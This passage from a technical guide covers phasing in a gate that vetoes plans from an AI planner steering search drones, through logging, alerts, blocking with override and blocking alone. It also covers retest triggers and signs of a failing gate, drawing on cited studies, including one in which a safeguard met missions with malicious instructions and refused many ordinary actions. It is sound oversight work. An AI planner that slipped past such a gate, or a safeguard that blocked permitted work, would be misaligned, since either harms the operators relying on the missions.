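| Stage | What happens to a plan the gate would block | Evidence needed to enter the stage |
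|---|---|---|
| Logging only | It goes ahead, and the team records the verdict. | The software runs reliably on past cases. |
| Alerts | It goes ahead unless a person stops it. | The gate beats the distance rule on the planner's own wrong plans. |
| Blocking with override | It waits until a person releases it. | Alerts help people stop wrong plans, and the benefit would outweigh the cost of delay. |
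| Blocking alone | Nobody can release it. | People release so many wrong plans that blocking them all would cost less. |

These criteria follow from the cost rule and are not an established standard.

At the logging stage, the team can follow up on every plan, including those the gate would have blocked. At the alert stage, it can show reviewers a random half of the alerts and hide the rest. If reviewers stop just as many wrong plans without the alerts, the gate isn't helping.

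Before the gate starts to block plans, the team should measure how much the check delays the whole mission, not just how long the check itself takes. In one of Huang and colleagues' delivery missions, the rover read a label in 5.7 seconds, but putting down its cargo first and picking it up again afterward took about eight minutes. The median mission took 1,177 seconds, compared with 412 seconds under the lax rule.

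Whether to remove the override depends on how often the vetoed plans that people release turn out to be wrong. If a missed error does nine times as much harm as a false veto, blocking these plans does less harm when more than 10% of them are wrong. If people release 40 plans and 10 are wrong, the true share is probably between 14% and 40%, so the override does more harm than good. If only one of the 40 is wrong, the team should keep the override.

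A test of blocking with override needs real reviewers. Kekatos and colleagues could set their safeguard either to refuse uncertain actions or to pass them to an operator. In the second setting, they counted one of the nine violations as successful, effectively assuming that the operator would approve it. A real operator might have stopped that violation or, if tired, approved others.

A gate can have the authority to block some plans while it only logs its verdicts on others. Huang and colleagues let the rover take reversible actions on unverified assumptions and required proof only for irreversible actions. A stricter rule that required proof for every action was no safer in trials with accurate sensors, and it was slower. Its median run took 1.50 times as long as the fastest successful run of the same mission, compared with 1.10 times for their own rule. Similarly, a search gate could block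 plans that redirect the whole fleet but only log its verdicts on plans for short flights.

Once the gate blocks plans on its own, the team can keep measuring false vetoes by letting a small random sample of blocked plans run, provided that a bad plan would do little harm.

### When to test again

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New planner version or prompt | Run the planner on the test cases and recount the four outcomes. |
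| New terrain or type of missing person | Compare the map with past finds of that kind, then reset the thresholds. |
| New data source, such as phone locations | Test false and missing inputs, and check whether the planner uses the same source. |
| Drift in the veto rate | Find the cause, then repeat the tests it affects. |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that a component update may need only a local recheck if the component still meets the same requirements at its interface. But a new planner can send plans in the same format and make different mistakes, so an unchanged format isn't enough to justify limiting the recheck for a veto. Kekatos and colleagues note that suppliers update models on their own schedule. The team should record the planner version with every plan, and switch the veto back to only issuing alerts when the version changes unexpectedly.

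Monitoring the veto rate is easy but can miss serious changes. The gate in the earlier example blocks 205 of every 1,000 plans, or about 41 of every 200. In a sample of 200, the count would usually fall between 30 and 52 by chance. With the better planner, the gate would block about 32 of every 200, which is within that range, even though the share of correct vetoes would have fallen from 34% to 9%. Regularly submitting plans that the team knows to be right or wrong would show whether the gate itself had changed, but detecting the fall in correct vetoes would require a new test on the planner's own plans.

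### Signs of a failing gate

- **It almost never fires.** The planner may have improved, but the threshold could also be too lenient, or the software might accept a plan whenever the map fails to load. Submitting ten plans that the gate should block will help to separate these explanations. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues recommend auditing approvals as well as rejections, and missed errors will be among the approvals.
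- **People almost always override it.** If the released plans turn out to be right, the gate is too strict. If reviewers release plans within seconds, they may have stopped reading them. The team can check by adding a few plans that it knows to be wrong and stopping any that reviewers release before a drone moves.
- **It blocks every plan of one kind.** A gate that rejects every search across water may have lost its record of bridges.
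- **It mostly gets in the way of good plans.** In Kekatos and colleagues' test with Llama, the safeguard refused an average of 4.6 actions in ordinary missions and 2.4 in missions with malicious instructions. The planner could try again after a refusal, but most of the inconvenience fell on missions that were not under attack.
- **Its verdicts don't respond to the evidence.** If moving the last known point to the next valley changes nothing, the gate may be reading an old map. Kekatos and colleagues found several faults in their own test software that could spoil a run without producing an error message, so a lack of warnings doesn't mean that the gate is working.
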